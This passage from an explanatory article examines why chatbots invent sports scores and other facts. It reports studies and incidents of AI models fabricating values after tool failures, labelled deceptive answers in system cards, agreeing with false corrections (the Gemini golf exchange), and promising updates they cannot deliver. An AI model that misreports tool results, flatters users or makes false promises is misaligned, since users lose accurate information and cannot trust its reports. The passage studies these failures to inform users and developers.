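A tool can also return a useless result for a valid request. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when this happens. They wrote 1,024 questions about fictional records in 16 kinds of internal system, including banking, flights and weather. Each question asked for an exact value, such as an account balance, that the model could get only from a tool. The test setup forced the model to call the tool, and every call returned the same unusable result, so trying again didn't help.

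Sethi and colleagues counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning or declined for a false reason, such as a policy that didn't exist. Their main results cover the 688 questions that asked for something the tool was supposed to provide.

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest answers 14.1 per cent of the time when instructed to base its answer on the value from the tool. In nearly all of these answers, it gave a value without a warning. The rate was 10.2 per cent without that instruction and 12.1 per cent with a stricter version of it.

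The average hides large differences between kinds of failure. The middle column below gives football-score equivalents, which were not part of the experiment.

| What the tool returned | Equivalent for a score | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Value hidden behind "[REDACTED]" | Score available only to subscribers | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | Score field full of random characters | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | Half-time score | 18.6% |
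| Needed field missing | Team names and stadium, no score | 14.0% |
| Empty result | No record of the match | 8.1% |
| Text cut off before the value | Extract ends before the score | 3.5% |
| Server error, marked as an error | Feed reports that it is down | 0.0% |
| Timeout, marked as an error | Feed takes too long to reply | 0.0% |

The top six results all had a status of "ok", and the bottom two had a status of "error". The model reported the failure every time the result was marked as an error, but often didn't when it had to work out for itself that something was wrong.

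The 14.1 per cent figure therefore depends on the mix of failures, which the researchers set to equal shares. It would be close to zero if every failure came with an error message and about 19 per cent if none did. It is not an estimate of the failure rate of a real score feed.

"Fabrication" here also covers more than invented numbers. By this definition, a model that answers "The balance is [REDACTED]" has fabricated, though that answer would fool few users. Outdated values are more worrying for sport because an old score looks exactly like a current one. An empty result can also mislead if the model treats a missing score as 0–0 or a missing record as proof that there is no match.

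Users can't count on a warning. Among 5,111 answers, only one gave a value and said that it might be unreliable.

The three other models in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, behaved similarly. Telling them to rely on the tool's value raised their fabrication rates by 6 to 17 percentage points compared with a prompt that didn't mention it.

#### A prompt that gives the model something else to report

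Sethi and colleagues also looked at nine software frameworks that developers use to build tools into AI products. None of the frameworks' standard prompts included instructions for what the model should do if a tool failed. The researchers tested three of these prompts and found dishonest answers at rates of 24.7 per cent with CrewAI's, 13.4 per cent with LlamaIndex's and 12.1 per cent with smolagents'. CrewAI's prompt most firmly required the model to finish with an answer.

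Such prompts can be quite pushy. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), another study with deliberately broken tools, notes that the default smolagents prompt includes "Don't give up!" and treats this as standard practice. The phrase may not do much harm, since smolagents had the lowest rate of the three.

The researchers then compared three ways of changing their own prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Dishonest answers |
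|---|---|
| None | 14.1% |
| Add an instruction to check the tool's result | 6.5% |
| Replace "rely on the tool" with an instruction to check the result | 4.5% |
| Require a line that marks retrieval as OK or FAILED, before the answer | 0.9% |

All three changes prompt the model to check the result, but only the last gives it a failure state to report when the check fails. Sethi and colleagues think this is why the last change works so much better. On individual questions, that change fixed 92 dishonest answers and caused one new one.

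This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that a model has nearly always decided whether to answer or abstain by its first token. The required line moves that choice to the start and makes "FAILED" a normal thing to write there.

But the line may not explain all of the improvement. The added instruction also lists what counts as a failure, including errors, empty results, redacted values and unreadable text, which are among the failures in the test. A model might do nearly as well with the list alone. Lai and Huang's models also had an approved phrase for abstaining, and some still answered most of the questions whose passages lacked the answer. So telling a model that it may abstain probably isn't enough.

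The effect was also smaller in the three frameworks. Adding the line reduced the rate from 28.3 to 6.1 per cent with CrewAI's prompt (on half of the domains), from 13.4 to 3.6 with LlamaIndex's, and from 12.1 to 5.8 with smolagents'.

Sethi and colleagues also didn't measure how often the new line would make a model reject a good score. Every tool result in their experiment was unusable, so "FAILED" was always the right thing to write.

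#### OpenAI's tests with broken tools

Some developers run similar tests before a release. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card says that earlier models made up information when a tool such as web browsing was unreliable. To reduce this, OpenAI trained the reasoning version of GPT-5 on tasks with tools that were disabled or returned errors, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't finish. In a test with broken browsing tools, OpenAI classed 11 per cent of this version's answers as deceptive, compared with 61 per cent for the older o3.

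Later models have improved only a little on that. In its GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI reports 9.1 per cent for that model and 9.4 per cent for GPT-5.1.

Every browsing call in the GPT-5.2 test returned an error. In the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, that kind of failure led to almost no dishonest answers, so the GPT-5.2 rate of about 9 per cent is surprisingly high. The tests used different models, questions and graders, and any of these could explain the gap. One possible reason is that Sethi's accounts and patients were fictional, so the model had learned nothing about them in training. Questions that need browsing are more likely to involve real people and organisations, and a model can always write something about those. The same is true of a famous football club.

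In a test reported in the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI asked questions about images after removing the images. GPT-5.2 still answered 88.8 per cent of the time when the prompt had strict output requirements, such as giving only an integer, and 54 per cent of the time when the requirements were looser. GPT-5.1 answered about 34 per cent of the time in both cases. OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 put following the format ahead of abstaining. By the same logic, "Just give me the score, nothing else" could make an invented score more likely, because "I can't find it" breaks the format.

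OpenAI also checked GPT-5.4 for deception in more ordinary use. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes taking real conversations with GPT-5.2, removing identifying details, and having the new model write a new final reply. OpenAI concluded that a very significant increase in deceptive behaviour was unlikely. This test is useful for spotting a model that has got worse, but it doesn't isolate what happens when a score lookup fails.

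### The answer departs from the page

Finally, a model can report something else even when the right score is in its context. This seems less common than the earlier failures. In Gurram's runs without altered calls, DeepSeek-V3 used the correct details in its tool calls 73.9 per cent of the time and got the whole task right 69.3 per cent of the time, so about 94 per cent of the runs with correct details ended in a correct answer. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figure was about 91 per cent.

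Lai and Huang's models did worse, missing 13 to 28 per cent of the answers that were in a true passage. Some of those misses were abstentions, which frustrate the user but don't give them a false score.

OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT are better still. It reports a hallucination rate below 1 per cent for GPT-5.2 with browsing on in each of five subject areas, including current events and news. In a large sample of real traffic, it classed 1.6 per cent of the model's answers as deceptive, a category that includes misreporting what a tool returned. But most news questions are about events that have already happened and that several outlets have covered. A match in progress is harder because the right answer changes every time somebody scores.

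### Score feeds in chat products

A score feed removes some of the guesswork because it sends the teams, the score and the time as separate data, instead of a paragraph the chatbot has to interpret. The Gemini app, ChatGPT and the league apps described earlier all have some source of sports data.

A user also needs to know whether the app checks the feed for every question about a score, which competitions the feed covers, and what the app does when the feed doesn't have the score. A chatbot with an excellent feed for the World Cup may fall back on ordinary web search for Northport, and it may not tell the user that it has done so.

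### A check on whether the match is over

Feeds commonly include a status field, which says whether a match is scheduled, in progress or final. A developer can use it to prevent most of the errors in this section without relying on the model's judgement. Let $s$ be the status, $u$ the time of the feed's last update, $t$ the current time, and $a$ the oldest update the developer will accept. The software then allows

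$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} \text{the final score} & \text{if } s = \text{final} \\ \text{the current score, with the time } u & \text{if } s = \text{in progress and } t - u \le a \\ \text{no score} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At 21:20, the feed lists Northport 2–1 Eastvale as in progress, last updated at 21:19. With $a$ set to two minutes, the chatbot can answer, "Northport lead 2–1 as of 21:19. The match isn't over." If the feed had stopped updating at 21:05, the chatbot would have to say that it has no current score.

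The details need some care:

| Status in the feed | What the chatbot may report |
|---|---|
| Scheduled | The kick-off time, and a forecast if it is labelled as one |
| In progress or half-time | The current score and the time of the update |
| End of normal time in a knockout match that is level | The current score, and that extra time or penalties may follow |
| Postponed | That the match hasn't taken place |
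| Abandoned | The score when play stopped, and that there is no final result yet |
| Final | The final score |
| Missing or unrecognised | No score |

This rule would have stopped Grok from calling 28–28 a final score and Coinbase from announcing a Norway win before kick-off, if the feed had the right status.

The developer also has to decide where to apply it. A line in the prompt is easy to add, but the model may not follow it. It is safer for the software to check the status first and pass the model a clear error if there is no usable score. Sethi and colleagues suggest marking silent failures this way. Their results imply that it should reduce fabrication, but they haven't tested it.

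An even safer design is to have the software write the sentence with the score, straight from the feed, and let the model write only the text around it. The model could still invent a late headed goal, so the software would also need to restrict goalscorers to those in the feed.

Gurram's attempt to check finished answers for unsupported numbers worked badly. His software made the agent abstain if its answer contained a number that appeared in none of the tool results. GPT-4o-mini abstained 62 times because of this rule, but only about a quarter of those abstentions were on tasks it got wrong without the check. Numbered lists and parts of dates also triggered the rule. A check for football would have to look specifically for scores and words such as "won" and "beat".

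A chatbot with only web search can't read a status field, but it can still check the time. A football match has two 45-minute halves and a break of about 15 minutes, so one that kicked off at 20:00 can't normally finish before 21:45. Any page that gives a final score at 21:20 must be a prediction, a report on another match or a mistake. The chatbot needs only the actual kick-off time and the current time to rule it out.

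Neither check helps if the chatbot has picked the wrong match. Last season's Northport game, for example, is marked "final" in every feed. The software should therefore also compare the teams, competition and date with the question, and ask the user when more than one match fits. The status rule will sometimes hold back a score that a fan could find in seconds, especially in small leagues with slow feeds or none, but the user will at least know to look elsewhere.

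## Why do an apology and a promise to check not fix it?

Suppose the chatbot says that Northport won 3–1, and the user, who is listening to the match on the radio, objects. A typical reply would be, "You're right, I apologise. I'll check the score and get back to you." The user waits, but nothing more will happen until they write again, unless the chatbot has also made a tool call or set up a scheduled task.

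### Nothing runs between messages

An ordinary chat model runs only while it is writing a reply, so once the reply ends, nothing is running that could notice when the match ends. "Let me check" can still be true if the model searches within the same reply, but "I'll get back to you" requires something to start the model again later.

If the user returns at half past ten and types "Well?", the harness sends the model the whole conversation, which now contains a question, a false score, an objection, an apology and a promise.

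Let $S$ be the real score, $y$ the model's first answer and $a$ its apology. The model produced both $y$ and $a$ from the context $c$ and some random sampling, without any contact with the match, so

$$P(S \mid c, y, a) = P(S \mid c)$$

The apology makes the context longer, but the model is no better placed to give the score than it was before.

The user's objection can add a little information. In the made-up percentages used earlier, a report that began "Northport won" had a 25 per cent chance of continuing with 2–1 and a 9 per cent chance of continuing with 3–1. If a user who knows the result says only that 3–1 is wrong, the chance of 2–1 rises to 0.25/0.91, or about 27 per cent, so the model's second answer is still a guess.

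The promise may even make another invention more likely. In ordinary writing, people who say they'll check usually come back with an answer, so "I've checked, and it finished 2–1" is a natural next line. Similarly, some of Gurram's models wrote a request for a tool and then made up its result in the same reply.

The false score also stays in the context, where the model can build on it. If told that the match is still going, a chatbot might answer that Northport "lead 3–1", which corrects the status but keeps the invented goals.

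### Scheduled tasks, and how to see one

Some chatbots can now start a task at a chosen time without a new message. Software outside the model runs the model again at that time with the saved instructions. ChatGPT and Gemini both offer this, with different limits.

| Feature | Who can use it | How often it can run | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | Free and paid users, within account limits | Once a day on the free plan, up to hourly on eligible paid plans | The "Scheduled" page |
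| Gemini scheduled actions | Paying subscribers and some Workspace customers at launch | At times the user sets | The "Scheduled actions" page |
| Gemini Spark schedules | Google AI Ultra subscribers in some countries | Hourly or less often, or when a monitored topic changes | The "Schedules" page |

According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a user can ask for a task in an ordinary conversation, and ChatGPT confirms it there. Free users can have three active tasks, Plus users five and Pro users fifteen. Monitoring tasks look for changes and can stop once a condition is met, such as the end of a match. Scheduled tasks don't work in voice chats, so a spoken "I'll let you know" isn't evidence that a task exists.

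Google introduced scheduled actions in June 2025. *Plan ahead with scheduled actions in the Gemini app* (Citron, 2025) lists updates on a favourite sports team as an example. According to 9to5Google, a card in the chat with a "Pause" button confirms the scheduled action. Gemini Spark, Google's newer product for longer tasks, can also monitor sport, but Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* warns that these monitors are "not ideal for tracking fast-moving data".

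Hourly checks are slow for football too. If a task runs at 21:20 and the match ends at 21:50, the user won't hear the result until 22:20. On ChatGPT's free plan, the user can't choose an exact time, only a window such as "night".

The page that lists the tasks is better evidence than the conversation, because a model can write "I've set a reminder" without setting one, just as it can invent a score. In ChatGPT, the user can look for the task under "Scheduled". Gemini Spark sorts its schedules into "Ongoing", "Paused" and "Completed". If the task isn't listed, the only evidence that it exists is the chatbot's claim.

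Even a listed task may not run. ChatGPT pauses a task when the user deletes its chat, and Spark skips a run if the user has reached a usage limit. When a task does run, its search can still fail in any of the ways the previous section described.

### Rory McIlroy's second shot

In a conversation that Sanity Unleashed published about the 2026 Masters golf tournament, Gemini apologised several times, with different results. The user spoke to Gemini on 13 April, the day after Rory McIlroy won. This is one person's transcript, which the author shortened, and it doesn't show which version of Gemini answered or whether it ran a search.

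The user first asked who had won the Masters exactly twice. Sanity Unleashed reproduces the answer, a list of ten names that omits McIlroy, who had joined that group the day before. After a question about three-time winners, the user asked how many majors (the four most important tournaments in men's golf) McIlroy had won. Gemini answered five, counting the previous day's win but leaving out his 2025 Masters title. It also said that the 2026 win had completed his career Grand Slam, meaning a win in each of the four majors.

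Both claims were wrong. PGA Tour's *Masters Sunday* (2026) calls the win his sixth major, and AP (2026) reports that he completed the Grand Slam a year earlier, when he beat Justin Rose in a playoff.

When the user asked about the 2025 Masters, Gemini described that playoff correctly. So it could produce the missing fact, but only after the user named the tournament. When the user pointed out that the earlier answer had left it out, Gemini apologised for the "oversight" and listed six titles (two Masters, two PGA Championships, one US Open and one Open Championship), but still gave the total as five.

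The user had to point out that this made six. Gemini agreed and praised the user's "sharp eye". The correction worked because the conversation already contained everything needed for the sum. But Gemini had kept the total of five after the list it came from changed, which shows that an old answer can remain after an apology.

A few questions later, the user asked about McIlroy's second shot at the 18th hole. Gemini called the shot the defining moment and described a distance of about 175 yards, a breeze and a birdie (one stroke under par). The table compares that account with the user's correction and the PGA Tour and AP reports.

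| Detail | Gemini | The user | Published reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | Right side of the fairway | Hit the trees | Far to the right, close to the 10th fairway |
| Second shot | 8-iron to within six feet of the hole | Into a bunker | 8-iron over the trees and into the front bunker |
| Score on the hole | Birdie | Not mentioned | Bogey, one stroke worse than par |
| Total for the tournament | 12 under par | 11 under par | 12 under par |

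The user was right about the bunker but gave the wrong total. McIlroy began the day at 11 under par and shot one under, so he finished at 12 under. Gemini still replied, "You have the details of that 18th hole exactly right." The user later admitted the mistake in a footnote, which also noted that Gemini hadn't objected to it.

Gemini therefore accepted a true correction and a false one in the same reply. Its agreement told the user nothing about which was which.

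The correct total is a clue to how Gemini put the story together. McIlroy was 13 under when he reached the 18th, so a birdie would have taken him to 14 under. Twelve under fits the real bogey, which Gemini hadn't mentioned. Gemini probably had the winner and the final total from some source, then wrote a championship finish to go with them. The correct 8-iron may have come from the same source or been a good guess.

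The user then asked why it had happened, and Gemini replied that it had tried to reconstruct a "memory" instead of checking the play-by-play. The model wrote this explanation the same way it wrote the birdie, and nothing in the transcript shows that it consulted a record of its own computation. Such an explanation can be right, but the user can't tell from the chat whether it is.

### Changing a wrong answer and changing a right one

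A chatbot that gives way whenever a user objects will correct some errors and spoil some right answers. Suppose a share $r$ of its answers are right before the user objects. The objection puts right a share $g$ of the wrong answers and spoils a share $h$ of the right ones. The change in accuracy is

$$(1-r)\,g - r\,h$$

If 80 per cent of the answers start out right, and the objection leads the model to correct half of the wrong ones but change a fifth of the right ones to wrong ones, accuracy falls by 6 percentage points ($0.2 \times 0.5 - 0.8 \times 0.2 = -0.06$). A study that reports only how many errors a model corrected would miss this fall.

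Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, cite two early studies of the problem. Sharma and colleagues showed that chatbots can put agreeing with a user ahead of the truth, which researchers call sycophancy. Laban and colleagues challenged models with questions such as "Are you sure?" and reported that performance dropped. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed the user's opinion and asked models to review their own reasoning. Without outside feedback, the models often failed to improve and sometimes did worse. Those were reasoning problems, where rereading can at least reveal a mistake, but a model can't find tonight's score by reviewing its answer.

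#### What happens after a model gives in

Dutta and colleagues tested what a model does after it accepts a false correction. They started with 1,500 factual questions and kept, for each model, only those it answered correctly in two wordings. They then pressured the model in up to four steps: a contradiction, a confident assertion, repeated insistence and an appeal to authority. As soon as the model adopted the false answer, they saved the conversation and asked the question again, once with the conversation in the context and once in a fresh chat.

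| Model | Gave in | Then correct in the same chat | Then correct in a fresh chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 92.5% | 100.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |

The first two models gave in about equally often, but the DeepSeek model always recovered in the same chat and the Llama model hardly ever did. The final question's wording differed between the two kinds of chat, so the last two columns don't isolate the effect of the old conversation.

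A later check with identical wording isolates the effect of the earlier conversation. In 46 cases where Llama had given in, it answered 16 correctly with the full conversation in the context. It answered 42 correctly when the researchers replaced the conversation with just the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. They found no clear difference for the Qwen and DeepSeek models.

A false answer in the context can seriously harm later answers, but how much depends on the model and on how the false answer is presented. Across 167 cases, models repeated the false answer 70 times when the earlier conversation stated it as fact, but only 13 times when it appeared as an unverified quotation.

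Another experiment in the paper resembles the golf conversation. Dutta and colleagues took 115 cases in which three small models had already given in, and had a simulated user make a new claim. When the user offered no evidence, the models answered correctly in 110 cases if the claim was true, but in only 7 if it was false. Adding true evidence that contradicted the false claim raised the 7 to 33. In these cases, the answer depended far more on what the user claimed than on whether it was true. An automatic grader produced the counts, and they exaggerate how suggestible the models are in general, because every case came from a model that had already given in once.

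The exact script also matters a lot. Under twelve other ways of applying pressure, the three models tested gave in 13 to 29 percentage points less often on average.

#### Repeated false statements and newer models

In a *Scientific Reports* study, Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", and repeated them to seven models up to 50 times. Financial Express reports that GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first but accepted 18 after 50 repetitions. In 34 of 100 sequences, it switched between accepting and rejecting the same claim. Across all repetitions, the share of false statements that models affirmed ranged from about 0.08 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3 per cent for GPT-3.5.

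All seven models gave in more easily on obscure topics, according to the university's account, Kelley's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*. A lower-league match is a very obscure topic.

The most encouraging result for second attempts comes from the same experiment, in which four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) corrected every error that the researchers showed them again in new conversations. But a model can reject a five-sided square using only its training, and it needs more than that to reject a wrong score for tonight's match.

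All seven models are old by now, and newer ones do seem harder to manipulate. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla found that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resisted their attempts at manipulation in all five subject areas they tried. But in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), Tan, Chin and colleagues tested whether models accept good corrections and resist bad ones. According to A*STAR's summary of the result, *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026), even cutting-edge models can yield to persistent misleading arguments.

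Greater resistance is a problem when the model is wrong. In Stuff (2026), a researcher describes asking ChatGPT about a reference to Hitler in the film *Good Will Hunting*. The film has no such scene, but ChatGPT described one in detail. His group then asked five leading models about invented scenes in films and novels, and found that models could keep defending their false answers when challenged with facts.

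When a user challenges a live score that a chatbot invented, the chatbot should withdraw it, then either look up the real score or say that it can't. It shouldn't insist on 3–1 or change it to 2–1, because both scores are guesses.

### A lie, bullshit or neither

People who wait for a promised update and never get one often say that the chatbot lied. Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, made the case for calling it lying in January 2023. He had asked ChatGPT whether tweets about scientific articles increase citations, and it said that a study by the American Association for the Advancement of Science had found a 9 per cent increase. Davis searched for the study and asked an editor at the association's magazine about it, but couldn't find it. When he asked ChatGPT for the source, it apologised and said it couldn't find one.

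Davis (2023), in *Did ChatGPT Just Lie To Me?*, defines a lie as a statement the speaker knows is false and makes in order to deceive. He contrasts it with "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Davis thought the invented study could have passed for bullshit until ChatGPT admitted inventing it, and that the admission made it a lie.

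That argument is weak, because people also admit to errors they have only just discovered. A broken promise is better evidence of lying. A model has no information about the score, but its context may well describe its tools. If none of them can schedule anything, "I'll get back to you" contradicts information the model has. Saying "I've checked" without searching is stronger evidence still, because the conversation shows that no check took place. But a false promise alone doesn't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone, which the second half of Davis's definition requires.

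Calling it bullshit avoids that difficulty. A model that writes "You're absolutely right" after both a true correction and a false one, as Gemini did about the golf, is behaving as if the truth made no difference. Promises to check fit the same description if the model makes them whether or not it can check. But Frankfurt was describing people, and in Davis's summary the bullshitter is trying to persuade or flatter, an aim a model may not have. Complete indifference isn't quite right either, because training can make models somewhat sensitive to what they don't know, as the abstentions in earlier sections show.

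Several readers who commented on Davis's article thought neither word applied. Teresa Kubacka argued that ChatGPT has no notion of truth and so cannot lie. Another reader suggested that the apology came from training text in which researchers apologise after their studies are disputed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of language models, makes a similar point in *ChatGPT in Shambles*, where he puts "lied" in quotation marks and says ChatGPT "doesn't really lie".

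*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* uses the term "careless speech" for an answer to a factual question that the product presents as authoritative and that, for instance, contains invented facts or lacks any sign of uncertainty. The term doesn't depend on what goes on inside the model. "Northport won 3–1" fits this definition well, but "I'll get back to you" fits less well because it is a promise rather than an answer to a factual question.

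An experiment could narrow the dispute over whether to call these promises "bullshit" or "lies". "Bullshit" would fit better if a model promised updates equally often with and without a scheduling tool. "Lie" would be easier to defend if measurements showed that the model internally represented its inability to deliver the updates when it promised them. The user gets no score in either case, and a single transcript isn't enough to tell which word fits.

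### When a second attempt helps

A second attempt can work if the first answer missed something the model could already reach. Marcus asked ChatGPT for a table of US states and got fewer than half of them. ChatGPT apologized, but its next table left out Alaska. It apologized again and offered to verify, and then Alaska was back. The state names were in the model's training data, so asking again had a fair chance of producing them.

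The chatbot needs new information for its second attempt at tonight's score, and a real search can supply it. Asking it to open the league's website and give the score with a link and the match time is therefore more useful than asking whether it is sure. The user should then open the link, since a search can return a preview or an old page.

Pasting in a source also works. If a user copies the league's live page into the chat, the score is in the chatbot's context, and it can summarise the match or explain how the result would affect the table. The user already has the score by then. The pasted text has to be right, because the chatbot may follow a false page just as readily.

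A fresh chat removes the false score and the argument about it. This clearly helped Llama 3.2 3B, but it doesn't help every model. Dutta and colleagues also tested larger models hosted by other companies. After 87 cases in which these models gave in, they answered correctly 79 times in the old chat and 75 times in a fresh one. If the model doesn't search, it will just make a new guess about Northport in a fresh chat.

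A fresh chat also removes anything useful that the user had supplied. When a model reversed its answer, Dutta and colleagues had software ask it again in two fresh chats and keep the answer only if both agreed. This reduced false answers that persisted from 2 in 200 to none. In a separate 200 cases where the user's correction was true, right answers fell from 163 to none because the fresh chats had discarded the correction. A user who starts again should therefore carry over any score or link they have confirmed.

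Mike Caulfield, who writes about checking information online, recommends continuing the investigation instead of arguing with the model. He suggests follow-ups such as asking for the evidence for and against a claim, or asking the chatbot to look at the latest information, summarise how it changes the answer and provide a link. His advice appears in a September 2025 post included in Willison's *36 posts tagged "hallucinations"*.

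His main example was a photograph that Google's AI mode usually identified correctly but sometimes got wrong. The wrong answers had accurately summarised false pages, so a follow-up question could find better sources. The advice also applies to sport when the chatbot can search. "What is the evidence that this match has finished?" gives it something to look up without suggesting an answer, whereas "You're wrong, it was 2–1" gives it a score to agree with.

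## How do researchers measure invented answers about current events, and how common are they?

Researchers grade a chatbot by comparing its answers with an answer key. For questions about current events, such as "Who won Northport v Eastvale on 14 November 2026?", the key keeps changing.

| When someone asks | Right answer | What a right answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| A week before | Nobody yet | The chatbot compared the match date with today's |
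| At 21:20 that night | Nobody yet, Northport lead 2–1 | It had a current page or feed |
| The next morning | The final score | It probably searched, or it guessed well |
| Two years later | The final score | It searched, remembered or guessed |

By the last row, the question is an ordinary history question. Newer models may have learned the score in training, and if the researchers published their test, the models may have learned the question and answer together. A team that wants to test search must therefore keep writing new questions.

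### Accuracy scores and what they hide

Every answer is right, wrong or an abstention. Accuracy counts only the right answers, so it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. Results from Kazei's ConfabQA, described earlier, show how much this leaves out. The table scores two small models in two ways on its 488 post-cutoff questions.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 95 | 1 |
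| Abstained | 147 | 475 |
| Wrong | 246 | 12 |
| One point per right answer | 95 | 1 |
| Also minus one per wrong answer | −151 | −11 |

Qwen scores much higher on accuracy but much lower when each wrong answer loses a point. The ranking reverses when the penalty exceeds about 0.4 points, where the two scores are nearly equal ($95 - 246 \times 0.4$ and $1 - 12 \times 0.4$). Under the penalty formula that Kalai and colleagues proposed, a 0.4-point penalty corresponds to asking the model to answer only when it is at least 29 per cent sure. Someone waiting for a football score would presumably want a much higher threshold.

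Some benchmarks do record abstentions. OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and AA-Omniscience, from the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, subtracts a point for a wrong answer but nothing for an abstention. OpenAI limited SimpleQA to questions whose answers don't change, so it tests whether a model abstains when it can't recall a fact, not whether it can answer questions about current events.

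A model that abstained on every question would score zero under the stricter rule and beat both models in the table. So a penalty is useful only if the test also has plenty of questions the model can answer.

### Question sets that researchers keep renewing

RealTimeQA, which began in 2022, tested models on a new batch of news-quiz questions every week. FreshQA followed in 2023 with 600 questions, sorted partly by how quickly their answers change, and its team updated the answers as the facts changed.

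Later benchmarks generate questions automatically and test models that can search. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) argues that most tests of search are static and older than the systems they measure. It generates questions from recent edits to a knowledge source, then checks that each answer is true and correct for its date. Questions like these should be good at exposing stale answers, because an edit often means that an older answer has just stopped being true.

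*LiveNewsBench* (2026) generates its questions from recent news, with human-checked subsets. The news is meant to be newer than the model's training data, so a right answer should come from searching and not from memory. (LLMLagBench also uses dated news questions, but to find where a model's knowledge ends.)

This design handles leaks well, but it doesn't cover matches in progress. LiveNewsBench includes only questions whose answers don't change, which makes grading much easier. It could include "Who won last night?" but not "What's the score?" The LiveNewsBench team says it is working on an extension for questions whose answers change as events unfold.

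### False premises and results that don't exist yet

FreshQA also included questions with a false premise, such as questions about events that never happened. An example would be asking for the score when West Ham played Maccabi Tel Aviv. The right response is to reject the premise, and any score is an invention.

A model could do well on questions with false premises just by disputing every premise, so the test also needs true premises that sound unlikely. In 2025, two public broadcasters asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned. Both times, Gemini called this a misconception and suggested that the user might be thinking of science fiction.

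When a question asks for the final score of a match that hasn't started, the answer can't have leaked into the training data, and a lucky guess can't be mistaken for knowledge. But each question works only until the match ends, so researchers can't build a permanent test from a fixed list of them.

"Who won tonight's game?", asked at 21:20, is both a question with no answer yet and one that wrongly implies the game is over.

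### Audits by journalists

A benchmark usually tests a model through software that the researchers wrote. Journalists can instead type questions into the product itself and judge the answers, which also tests the product's search tool and hidden instructions. But they can't see why an answer went wrong, and reading thousands of answers by hand is slow.

Abstentions matter here too, as an early audit showed. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* covers 300 responses from three chatbots to 100 questions about the UK general election of July 2024. ChatGPT-4o generally answered, while Gemini often declined, so counting only errors would have made Gemini look better than it was.

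#### The EBU and BBC study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published the largest audit of this type, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions in 14 languages. They collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, starting a new chat each time.

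One broadcaster ran the test in two languages, so there were 30 × 4 × 23 = 2,760 possible answers. Journalists graded 2,709 of these, and the rest were refusals or were missing or ungraded. They judged each answer against the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so assistants didn't lose marks for news that broke later.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. They found significant sourcing problems in 31 per cent and significant accuracy problems in 20 per cent. The accuracy figure includes misquoting; the raw counts in the appendix give 17 per cent for factual accuracy alone.

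| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the fewest significant factual errors. The 45 per cent that news reports tend to lead with includes accurate answers with significant sourcing problems, so it is easy to misread as the share of false answers. For example, it would include a chatbot's correct answer that "Northport lead 2–1" if the chatbot didn't link to a source.

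The 17 per cent includes stale answers and misread sources, so it isn't a rate of invention either. The EBU calls outdated information one of the most common problems. Copilot gave two answers that had once been right. Asked who the Pope was, it named Francis and added that he had died on 21 April. Asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, it described those of 2024 and missed the ones held a month before the question. The wholly invented quotations are closer to a fabricated score. Perplexity, for example, attributed words to Birmingham City Council that the journalists couldn't find in the cited article or anywhere else.

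Results also depended heavily on the question. Nine per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 47 per cent of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. The death toll is the closest thing in the study to a live score, because the web was full of counts that had each been correct on the day they were published. The assistants still had trouble with it two months after the earthquake, when the count had largely settled.

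The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the broadcasters' 3,113 questions, including extra local ones, or 0.5 per cent. One BBC journalist complained that they filled gaps with explanation when the accurate answer was "we don't know". The EBU also cites NewsGuard, a company that audits chatbots by asking them about the news. In its audits, non-responses fell from 31 per cent in August 2024 to zero a year later. NewsGuard attributed the drop to the spread of web search, and linked it to a rise in false answers.

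#### Whether the figures have improved since

The BBC had run a smaller round in December 2024. In the BBC's own samples of answers (362 in the first round, 237 in the second), the share with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 per cent, too large a drop to attribute to chance. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 per cent, which could be chance with samples of this size. The BBC also switched from paid to free versions of some assistants between the two rounds.

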